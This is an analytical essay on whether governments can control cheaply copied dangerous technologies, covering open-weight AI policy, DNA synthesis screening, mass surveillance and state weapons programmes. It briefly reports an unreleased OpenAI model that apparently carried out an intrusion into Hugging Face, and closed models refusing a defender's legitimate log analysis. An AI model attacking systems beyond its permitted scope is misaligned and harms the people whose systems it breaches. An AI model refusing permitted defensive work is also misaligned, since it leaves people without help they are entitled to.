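The AI policy researcher Helen Toner thinks defenders should concentrate on the period between when a capability first appears in the most advanced models and when it reaches models that anyone can get. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls this period an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

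Toner was replying to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people indefinitely. She agrees with them about the danger but doubts that the plan would work. A government might keep track of the few developers who can build the newest models, but any fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

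Toner suggests that governments use the time to warn the operators of power grids and other vital services, build new AI capabilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for genetic material, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases, storing protective equipment and improving disease detection. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued more generally that limiting the spread of AI becomes less practical as more developers appear, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

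The delay before open-weight models match closed ones is useful only if defenders can finish their work within it. Recently it has been about three to ten months. That is plenty of time for a two-week software repair, but not for a backlog of thousands. It is too short for a new vaccine, and much too short for replacing the ventilation in a country's buildings.

Toner suggests two ways to give defenders more time to prepare. Developers can delay the wide release of a new capability, or experts can forecast it earlier so that preparation starts before it exists. She thought AI companies' own tests already gave a clear enough forecast that AI would help novices make known viruses, and that preparations should begin at once. But earlier forecasts are less certain, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't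 work, while those that wait for proof may be unprepared.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. AI might advance so quickly that several new dangers arrive together, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable, leaving no buffer.

#### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom favours acting even earlier, by slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them, so that the protection comes first or soon after. He calls this differential technological development.

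Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a protection against it in twelve, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in each unprotected year. Over the two-year gap, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Bringing the protection forward by a year, or delaying the danger by a year, cuts it to 5%. Delaying both by a year leaves it at about 10%. People who favour speeding up protections or delaying dangers therefore needn't oppose technology in general.

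The idea is harder to put into practice, because research often serves both attack and defense. An AI model that finds software flaws can help the software's makers fix them or help thieves exploit them. Biologists who study how a virus spreads may help people design a vaccine or a worse virus. Nobody controls the order of discovery worldwide either, so if one country holds back, another may simply get there first. The idea works best for technologies that are nearly useless for attack, such as masks, air filters and disease surveillance. Governments can speed those up without persuading anyone else to slow down.

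### The dispute over open-weight models

The question of who gains from wider access became a public dispute in July 2026, when more than 70 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging American policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The first signatories included Nvidia, Meta and Palantir, and Google and OpenAI joined within days (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). By early August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026)).

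The signatories argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect new threats and practise against them. They said that more people could examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models would be risky too, because somebody could break into them or they could fail in ways outsiders can't see. The letter also lists benefits unrelated to security, such as lower prices and not depending on one supplier, which count towards *b* in the net-harm sense of the claim. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

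Their best example was an intrusion that month into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that the intrusion came mainly from one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The closed models it tried first refused, because the evidence of an attack triggered safeguards meant to stop people from carrying one out. Hugging Face finished the work with an open-weight model run on its own computers.

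Safeguards on closed models can therefore obstruct a defender during an emergency. But this doesn't show that everyone should be able to download such models. The developers could have offered verified defenders a version that didn't refuse their requests, or a trusted group could have kept a private model ready.

Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that he agreed with much of the letter. He disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models for such dangers before release. Justin Cappos, a professor of computer security at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can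 bypass them (CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards expecting an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term.

The two sides were partly talking about different fields. The signatories base their case for defensive value on computer security, where a fix can reach millions of users in days, and they don't mention biology in their letter. Amodei's strongest example comes from biology, where fixes can't reach people that quickly. Both sides also had money at stake, since many signatories sell chips, computing or services to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

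#### Whom withholding delays

Commey (2026) models the disagreement in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, where keeping an AI system closed delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A government agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights or use a foreign system, while a small hospital trying to protect its computers might have to wait. If attackers find a substitute sooner than defenders do, withholding gives the attackers a head start.

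Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of obtaining a substitute for the model, at a rate of *λ* per year. The chance that a group still has none after *t* years is then *e*^(−*λt*), which is also how much releasing the model would add to that group's access. In the central example, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so release would help the defenders more. But Commey also includes opportunists with few resources, the group this argument is mostly about. They have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

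The model then compares four policies, accounting for misuse, the wider benefits of access and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Commey ran it at the central values and again with 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at the central values (higher is better) | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then public release | −1.07 | 31.3% |
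| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Immediate open release with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges rather than measuring them, so the shares are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations and safeguarded release in 33.4%. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when misuse by opportunists is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Safeguards that experts can remove still help in the model because they deter opportunists who can't or won't remove them. If Cappos is right that anyone can bypass them, safeguarded release loses much of that advantage.

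Commey also gives a formula for whether a period of early access for defenders achieves anything. They have to put a protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *μ* and the period lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

At the central values, defenders need about five months on average (*μ* = 2.5), and the best waiting period, 1.72 years, gives them a 72% chance. If the protection took three years on average, as it might for a new vaccine distributed worldwide, the chance would fall to 23%. The same waiting period can therefore be much more useful for software than for biology.

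The model leaves out shocks that affect everyone at once, such as a leak, and treats access as all or nothing. More importantly, it takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input. Commey notes that if the irreversible loss from a release is large enough, controlled access is better than open release, however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. For an AI model that could help a novice start a pandemic, the choice between the two depends mainly on the size of that loss and on how many opportunists would try.

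## What state oversight can and cannot prevent

A developer can withhold its own model, but only a government can make every developer do so, or punish people for using models already in circulation. Premise 6 is that states cannot close the gap without unacceptable drawbacks. Whether they can close it at all depends on whether they can make copying expensive again, expose it or bring it back under state control.

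### Information, materials and licences

Restricting information makes a technology harder to copy, because anyone who can't get the method has to work it out themselves. Bostrom considers censorship a stopgap at best, because secrets leak and other people make the same discoveries.

Governments can also try to stop researchers from producing dangerous knowledge. In July 2026 the White House restricted two categories of biological research, "dangerous gain-of-function research" and "international research of concern" (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on what the research could lead to. The policy can't stop a laboratory with no American ties from doing the same research. Restrictions may also slow useful science. Guerra, the RAND researcher, told Axios that she would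 reserve only the most easily misused biological data for legitimate scientists.

Controls on materials and machines also make copying harder to do and to hide, because a seller can ask who the buyer is. They fail when the ingredients are already widely available, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment. They can also fail if somebody invents a method that doesn't need the controlled items. Bostrom would therefore discourage research into more compact ways of enriching uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build.

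Licensing brings people and sites under official control. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biological laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. But licensing does nothing about people who never apply. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* says that American authorities have found unlicensed laboratories only by accident, as happened in Reedley. Licensed people can be dangerous too, like the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, and they can be careless. For years, the US Defense Department sent out live bacteria that it believed were dead.

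Deterrence by punishment aims to make people less willing to attack, not to make copying more expensive, and it depends on identifying the attacker. CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, notes that most people expect biological attackers to act covertly, which makes it essential to detect an attack and trace it quickly. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in an article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the United States is still not fully ready to do this. Even if attackers were always identified, punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual, who by definition will accept serious harm to themselves.

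Bostrom also considers asking inventors to be more careful. That might prevent accidents, but it has almost no effect on someone who intends harm.

### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks that surveillance comes closest to a general solution for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because it doesn't depend on the technology requiring a scarce ingredient or on attackers being deterred. He describes an imaginary system, the High-tech Panopticon, in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police or a drone. The police wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption, because the cameras would record what people typed.

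Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion out of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. But the $140 is an assumption about how far prices might fall. It allows 38 cents a day for the tag, the transmission and analysis of continuous video, and the officers. In countries that produce less than $1,000 per person a year, the system would cost more than 14% of output, so richer countries would have to pay. Bostrom expects savings on ordinary crime to cover the cost, if the system works.

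Whether it would work depends partly on how rare attackers are. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 of 8 billion, starts preparing an attack in a given year, and that the software flags 99% of them and one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then flag 7,920 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 innocent people for every plotter.

Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Even to meet that ratio, the software could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 a year. But an alarm needn't lead to prison, and if an officer could clear an innocent person in an hour, about 4,500 full-time officers could deal with all 8 million false alarms. False alarms are therefore manageable where a quick look is enough to clear someone, as it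 might be when the software suspects a bomb on a kitchen table, but they are a much bigger problem where dangerous work looks like ordinary biology.

The 80 plotters the software misses in the example are harder to deal with. If nuclear weapons were very easy to make, those 80 people could ruin 80 cities, and if a pandemic were easy to make, even one missed plotter might be too many. To have an even chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, the system would have to catch each of them with a probability of about 99.991%. More sensitive software would miss fewer plotters but flag more innocent people. Police would also have to arrive in time, which is easier if an attack takes a year to prepare than if it takes an afternoon.

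The system would also have to cover the whole world. If countries with 1% of the world's people refused to join, they would contain about 80 more unmonitored potential attackers. Bostrom concludes that if a single attack could kill billions, the world could not accept even one state's refusal. He therefore pairs preventive policing with much stronger global governance.

Governments are slow to agree even on measures far less intrusive than surveillance. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager 2022) describes eight years of talks on weapons that choose their own targets, which ended in 2021 with only an agreement to hold ten more days of discussion. Bostrom points out that governments might have only hours or days of warning about a vulnerability, while a surveillance system would take years to build. He considers building one in advance and leaving it mostly switched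 off, though he accepts that a government could later abuse it.

No state has come close to this level of surveillance, so the example shows only how demanding the task would be. But governments have a track record with more limited controls.

### Uranium and encryption

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century later, nine countries have them, and no private group is known to have had one. This is the best evidence that states can contain a dangerous technology for decades.

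Treaties have helped limit the spread of dangerous weapons. Most countries promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check their nuclear sites. Trager argues that letting a few powerful states keep their weapons helped, because this gave them a reason to stop others from getting them, while promises of protection reassured countries that went without. He thinks treaties can be useful even when states break them. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a huge scale, but the ban still kept scientists from openly admitting that they worked on them.

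It is hard to know how much nuclear treaties have achieved, since many countries may never have wanted the bomb. Some critics think that sharing civilian nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped a few states move towards building one. The cost of making fissile material has probably done more than agreements between governments to keep private groups from building a bomb.

The American attempt to limit encryption went much worse. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, and until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home, but companies could generally export only software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student used idle machines to break one in eight days, and in 1997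 a Californian student broke another in three and a half hours.

Strong encryption spread despite the US government's efforts to control it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, which Americans could legally export and foreigners could scan. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials decrypt them with a spare key. A researcher found a way to block this access, and hardly anyone bought the device.

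By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption the following year. The controls had mostly delayed ordinary users abroad, who had to use weak software, while anyone determined to get strong encryption could get PGP. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weak keys created to comply with the old export rules.

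Several differences explain the two outcomes. A bomb needs a material that few people can produce, the nuclear powers agreed that others should not have the bomb, and few businesses wanted weapons-grade uranium. An encryption program, by contrast, is only a file. Foreign companies were willing to sell the encryption that American companies couldn't, and every bank and online shop wanted secure messages. Newer technologies fall between these two cases.

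| Technology | What a government can hold back | Suppliers | Lawful demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Very few | Small |
| Encryption | Nothing, once someone publishes the code | Hundreds, in many countries | Enormous |
| Made-to-order DNA | The product and the machines that make it | Many, in several countries | Large |
| Training a leading AI model | Specialised chips | Very few | Large |
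| Running a published AI model | Very little, once people have downloaded it | Anyone with a copy | Enormous |

### DNA made to order

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to the customer's design. Biosecurity specialists regard this as a choke point because the product is physical and the seller can check the order and the buyer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists showed they could make a virus by chemical synthesis. Companies and the government then expanded American screening through a series of reactions. In 2009 some companies formed a consortium to run voluntary checks, but their competitors did not have to join.

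In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists, security officials and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, check that customers are legitimate and keep records, so that investigators can trace anything that gets through. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, published their letter as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week, and more than 50 others have since signed. The signatories concede that the evidence on AI and biological weapons is "genuinely mixed", but say that the case for screening doesn't depend on it.

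A White House policy issued on 5 November requires anyone with federal money for life science research to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. A government agency will test the screening software, and machines sold to laboratories must not run jobs that an approved screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

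It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, who include most of the people this argument is about. A later president could also change it. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Commerce Department to make DNA suppliers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in 2027, but a new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce both bills first.

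American law doesn't apply to a foreign company selling to a foreign customer. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that it could still influence many foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. The lists of dangerous sequences will also need constant revision. CSIS warns in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it judges that today's AI is still well short of that.

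The foundation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. However, a refused order can also lead to a report to the FBI, so a second attempt would be riskier than the first.

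#### RAND's nine layers

In August, RAND (2026) proposed combining nine controls. Guerra, the lead author, says that none of them is foolproof, but that together they should slow, expose or discourage an attacker at many points. The measures restrict access to dangerous information, screen purchases of materials, look for signs of misuse, and strengthen deterrence and response, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The strategy is meant for events at least ten times as deadly as COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths.

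Weak layers can together stop most attempts if they work independently. If each of nine layers stopped only 20% of the attempts that reached it, about 13% would get past them all. Like the steps in Sandberg and Nelson's chain, real layers are not independent, so the true figure would be higher.

RAND also counts preparing for epidemics as a form of deterrence. An attack is less attractive if doctors could quickly contain it. This gives governments some influence over the apocalyptic residual, whose members may not fear punishment but presumably want their attacks to succeed.

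### Powers over AI models

Governments have more power over an AI model while it stays on its developer's computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare argued that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. Congress has not passed a law requiring approval before release. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027.

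The European Union has firmer legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from models they publish openly. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also require a developer to recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded. If Anthropic had published the weights of its two models before June, the American order could have shut down the company's own service but would have left every other copy running.

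Some controls can still affect the use of a downloaded model. Websites can remove their copies, which makes the model harder for new users to find. Companies that rent out computing power can check their customers and refuse suspicious ones, but this doesn't stop people who own suitable chips. Courts can punish misuse afterwards.

Once a state has lost control of a model, the most useful controls may be on whatever else the user needs. If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, that person still has to obtain materials, and a DNA supplier can refuse the order wherever the instructions came from. An attack on a computer network may need nothing more than the model and a connection, so governments seldom have a similar way to block one. They have to rely mostly on defence, including the repairs that Toner wants people to make during the adaptation buffer.

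### Whether partial control is enough

Some writers think the spread of destructive power will make the state obsolete. Torres, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (Nautilus, 2019) that once anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, states can no longer provide the protection that justifies their existence.

A state can keep order even when it cannot protect its citizens from every threat. Since the late 1950s, no American government could have shielded its citizens from a full Soviet or Russian missile attack, yet the country did not collapse into a war of all against all. The government relied on the threat of retaliation, which works only against an enemy it can identify. But states also provide courts, hospitals and ordinary policing, and people would still need these in a world with more dangerous criminals.

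Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, make a more technical case for pessimism. They treat a successful agreement as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing course alone. The Cold War had few players, who could find such an arrangement by negotiating. Cheap technologies have a great many, and Kusnezov and Jones use a model in which people learn from experience to ask whether their behaviour would ever settle down. With *m* players, where *m* is large, it does so only if

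*α*/*β* ≥ √*m*, approximately.

Here *α*, which can't exceed 1, is how quickly people forget past results, and *β* is how strongly they favour whatever has worked before. With 10,000 players, behaviour stays chaotic unless *α*/*β* is at least 100, which requires *β* to be no more than 0.01. People would have to ignore their own experience and choose almost at random. Kusnezov and Jones conclude that if behaviour stays chaotic, there may be no equilibrium for regulators to find.

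The conclusion is too strong. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has an equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random. The model can therefore show that people never reach an equilibrium, but not that none exists. More importantly, many controls don't depend on people reaching one. A supplier who refuses to sell a dangerous product takes away an option, however unpredictably the customer behaves. The argument works better as a warning against relying on treaties and shared norms to restrain thousands of strangers.

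Partial controls can also gain time. Suppose that a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a good defence will take five years to build. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe until then is less than 1%. If controls cut the number of capable people tenfold, that chance rises to 61%.

That is a very large benefit from a measure that still leaves 100,000 people capable of causing a catastrophe, but it depends on the defence arriving. If the defence never came, the same tenfold cut would leave less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting through a century. Bostrom favours partial measures as a place to start, but warns that they cover only some dangers and may not last.

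## Whether states are the greater danger

Screening DNA orders, licensing laboratories and watching citizens all give governments more power. People who favour such controls usually assume that a dangerous technology is safest under state control. If they are wrong, a control could be affordable and effective and still leave people in more danger from their government than they had faced from one another. Premise 6 would then be true even of controls that work.

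### What states have done

In The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, Max Borders writes that nation-states hold all the records for mass killing, but he gives no figures. The best-known total comes from the political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mainly by adding a Chinese famine and deaths under colonial rule.

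Rummel built his totals from other people's estimates, many made before the Soviet archives opened. He blamed Stalin's government for about 43 million deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on later archival work, estimated that it deliberately killed about six million noncombatants, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps are included. He estimated that Nazi Germany deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants. Even on Snyder's lower figures, the two governments deliberately killed about 17 million people, more than 30 times the roughly half a million deaths that the Global Terrorism Database records between 1970 and 2020.

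Counting ordinary murder narrows the gap between killing by states and killing by private people. The United Nations counted an average of about 440,000 homicides a year between 2019 and 2021. The 61 conflicts in 2024 that involved at least one state caused about 129,000 battle deaths, according to figures cited in the U.S. Intelligence Community's annual threat assessment (2026). But private killers mostly kill one person at a time, and police forces exist partly to stop them, whereas states are unusual in being able to organise the killing of millions.

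States have also built the largest weapons programmes. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 a leak from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989.

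Anthropic notes in its September 2026 report on misuse that most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the organisation who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned its real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. This weakens the argument that large projects are safer because they need many willing helpers. A government can avoid refusals by not telling people what they are working on, which a group of three can hardly do.

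States have also killed far more people with such weapons than non-state groups have. Aum Shinrikyo's two main chemical attacks killed 21 people. Iraqi aircraft killed as many as 5,000 in a chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988.

This record is a good reason to fear states, but it doesn't show that wider access is safe. Governments will have these technologies whether or not private people do, so private access adds to that danger. Cheap copying also helps poor dictatorships that could not have paid for the original. Wider access would reduce the total danger only if it helped people resist or deter murderous governments. Encryption does help dissidents, and 3D-printed guns were of some use to fighters in Myanmar. A contagious disease would be almost useless for this, because it would kill the rebels and their families as readily as the police.

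### The anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI first pursued the wrong man, the former government scientist Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators eventually traced the material to the US Army's own biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. In 2008 Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist there, killed himself as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

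No court tested the evidence against Ivins. In 2011 a National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the laboratory work and found it consistent with the FBI's account but not enough by itself to establish the origin of the material.

If the FBI was right, Ivins carried out the deadliest biological attack in modern American history while working in a programme meant to protect against such attacks. His employer had given him the skill and materials that outsiders who want to carry out such an attack usually lack. He acted privately, not as part of government policy, and restricting access to a small group did not stop him. His case therefore shows that *N*, the number of capable actors, stays well above zero even when a state controls the technology. After the attacks the United States spent billions more on biological defence, and by 2009 about 15,000 people had approval to work with the most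 dangerous pathogens. The spending may have made the public safer overall, but it also gave more people the kind of access Ivins had.

### Who might be misusing AI now

Some people think states are also more likely than other actors to misuse newer technology. In its September report, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. All of these people had got around the company's ban on users in their countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions.

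| Work | Known link to a state | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal to alter a virus in ways that might make it more harmful | State-sponsored grant, with the work planned at a military institute | Refused the proposal, but later helped to edit the research |
| Study of how an animal virus adapts to new hosts | None stated, though the institution was credible | Mostly clerical help, from weaker models |
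| Grant proposal on how certain viruses evade immunity | State-associated laboratory | Drafted the whole proposal in about an hour |
| Catalogue of animal toxins and software to design variants | State-supported programme | Helped to develop both |
| Redesign of several toxins, mostly with medical aims | National research programme | Helped with the research and progress reports |

The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. The same work could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. In the last case Anthropic reported, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of some proteins vague in progress reports. This looks suspicious, but scientists also hide unpublished work from rivals. The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* is more alarming than this evidence justifies.

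A link to a state is weak evidence of a weapons purpose, because governments pay for much of the world's virology. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search can only find people with links to states, and it misses anyone running an open-weight model at home. The five cases show that scientists with state backing will go to some trouble to use American AI for research that others could misuse, but they can't show whether states or private people are more likely to misuse it.

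The evidence about weapons programmes themselves is better. The U.S. Intelligence Community judged in March 2026 that China, North Korea and Russia could probably still make and use biological weapons. It also said that Russian forces had used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian troops since 2022, and that Russian intelligence services had used nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018. The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter on biological defence, reports that the European Union imposed sanctions in June over the fatal poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and that Russia is building a new high-security laboratory at a military virology centre.

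States are using forbidden weapons now, while private groups hardly ever do. But American intelligence agencies found that most states with programmes for such weapons had developed them for small-scale uses, such as killing particular people. The agencies expected Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use unless its war in Ukraine changed significantly. They also think that hostile states keep their programmes partly because those states believe the United States and its allies have such programmes too. These are one government's judgements of its rivals, and in 2002 the same agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

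If states are the main danger, AI companies may be testing for the wrong thing. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object to the companies' focus on lone attackers and want separate tests for chemical weapons and explosives. They also propose joint teams of officials and company staff, because officials have secret intelligence about attackers while companies can see what people ask the models. This is a good case for broader testing, but it doesn't show that the neglected threat is the largest one.

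Mauroni doubts that AI would change much for states. He asks why Russia or China would want a newly designed weapon when old ones would work and a natural disease might be harder to trace. A simple calculation gives him some support. If an attack has six steps, doubling a weak actor's chance at each step multiplies its overall chance of success by 64, though that chance starts near zero. Raising a strong actor's chance at each step from 90% to 95% raises its overall chance only from 53% to 74%. States may therefore be the greater danger today, while private attackers account for most of the added risk from cheap copying.

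### Powers that could entrench tyranny

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that a world government strong enough to suppress every dangerous invention would itself make catastrophe more likely. He borrowed the idea from AI safety that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power, because power helps it achieve the goal. A government charged with protecting humanity for centuries must stay in office to do so. That gives it reasons to crush opponents, to block inventions that might enrich a rival class, and to keep the most powerful weapons for itself, so it would end up deliberately looking for the dangerous inventions it was meant to suppress.

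Such a government might also fail to do its job. Tabarrok points out that existing states could easily abolish harmful policies, such as subsidies for fossil fuels, but keep them because small groups profit. A similar group could take control of a world government, and no other state would be left to oppose it.

Parts of this argument go too far. Tabarrok expects at least 15% of the population to resent and resist such a government, and suggests that executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe. But governments rarely kill everyone who hates them, and a government that could watch everybody would have less need to do so.

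Tabarrok would rather let many people invent freely and quickly, so that protective technologies arrive along with dangerous ones. If an urn holds only two balls, a danger and its antidote, the danger comes out first half the time when people draw one ball at a time and never when they draw both together. The advantage nearly disappears in a fuller urn. With 100 balls drawn ten at a time, the danger and its antidote come out together only about 9% of the time, so the danger comes first in about 45% of cases. People must also manufacture and distribute an antidote after they discover it. Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of particular technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could reduce risk.

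Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to who would make the decisions. They think the study of human extinction has relied on a vision of the future that most people do not share, and that a wider public should decide which risks are worth taking. They warn that governments often use emergencies to gather powers and then keep them. For example, the fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch its nuclear weapons. They add that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that would run a surveillance system often create the hazards themselves. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, similarly call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritical thinking about security may lead.

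Cremer and Kemp ask why researchers rarely consider banning dangerous technologies. A ban could work well if it is imposed before anyone has developed the technology, or while only a few large laboratories can develop it. Once people can copy it cheaply and in secret, enforcing a ban raises the problem of surveillance again, as Joy conceded about his own proposal.

American experience since 2001 supports some of these fears. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, and the National Security Agency later used it to secretly collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. The next year, an official oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the country. Congress ended the bulk collection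 in 2015. A democracy can therefore take such powers back, but in this case it needed a leak, a free press and an elected legislature, and there might be none of these under a world government.

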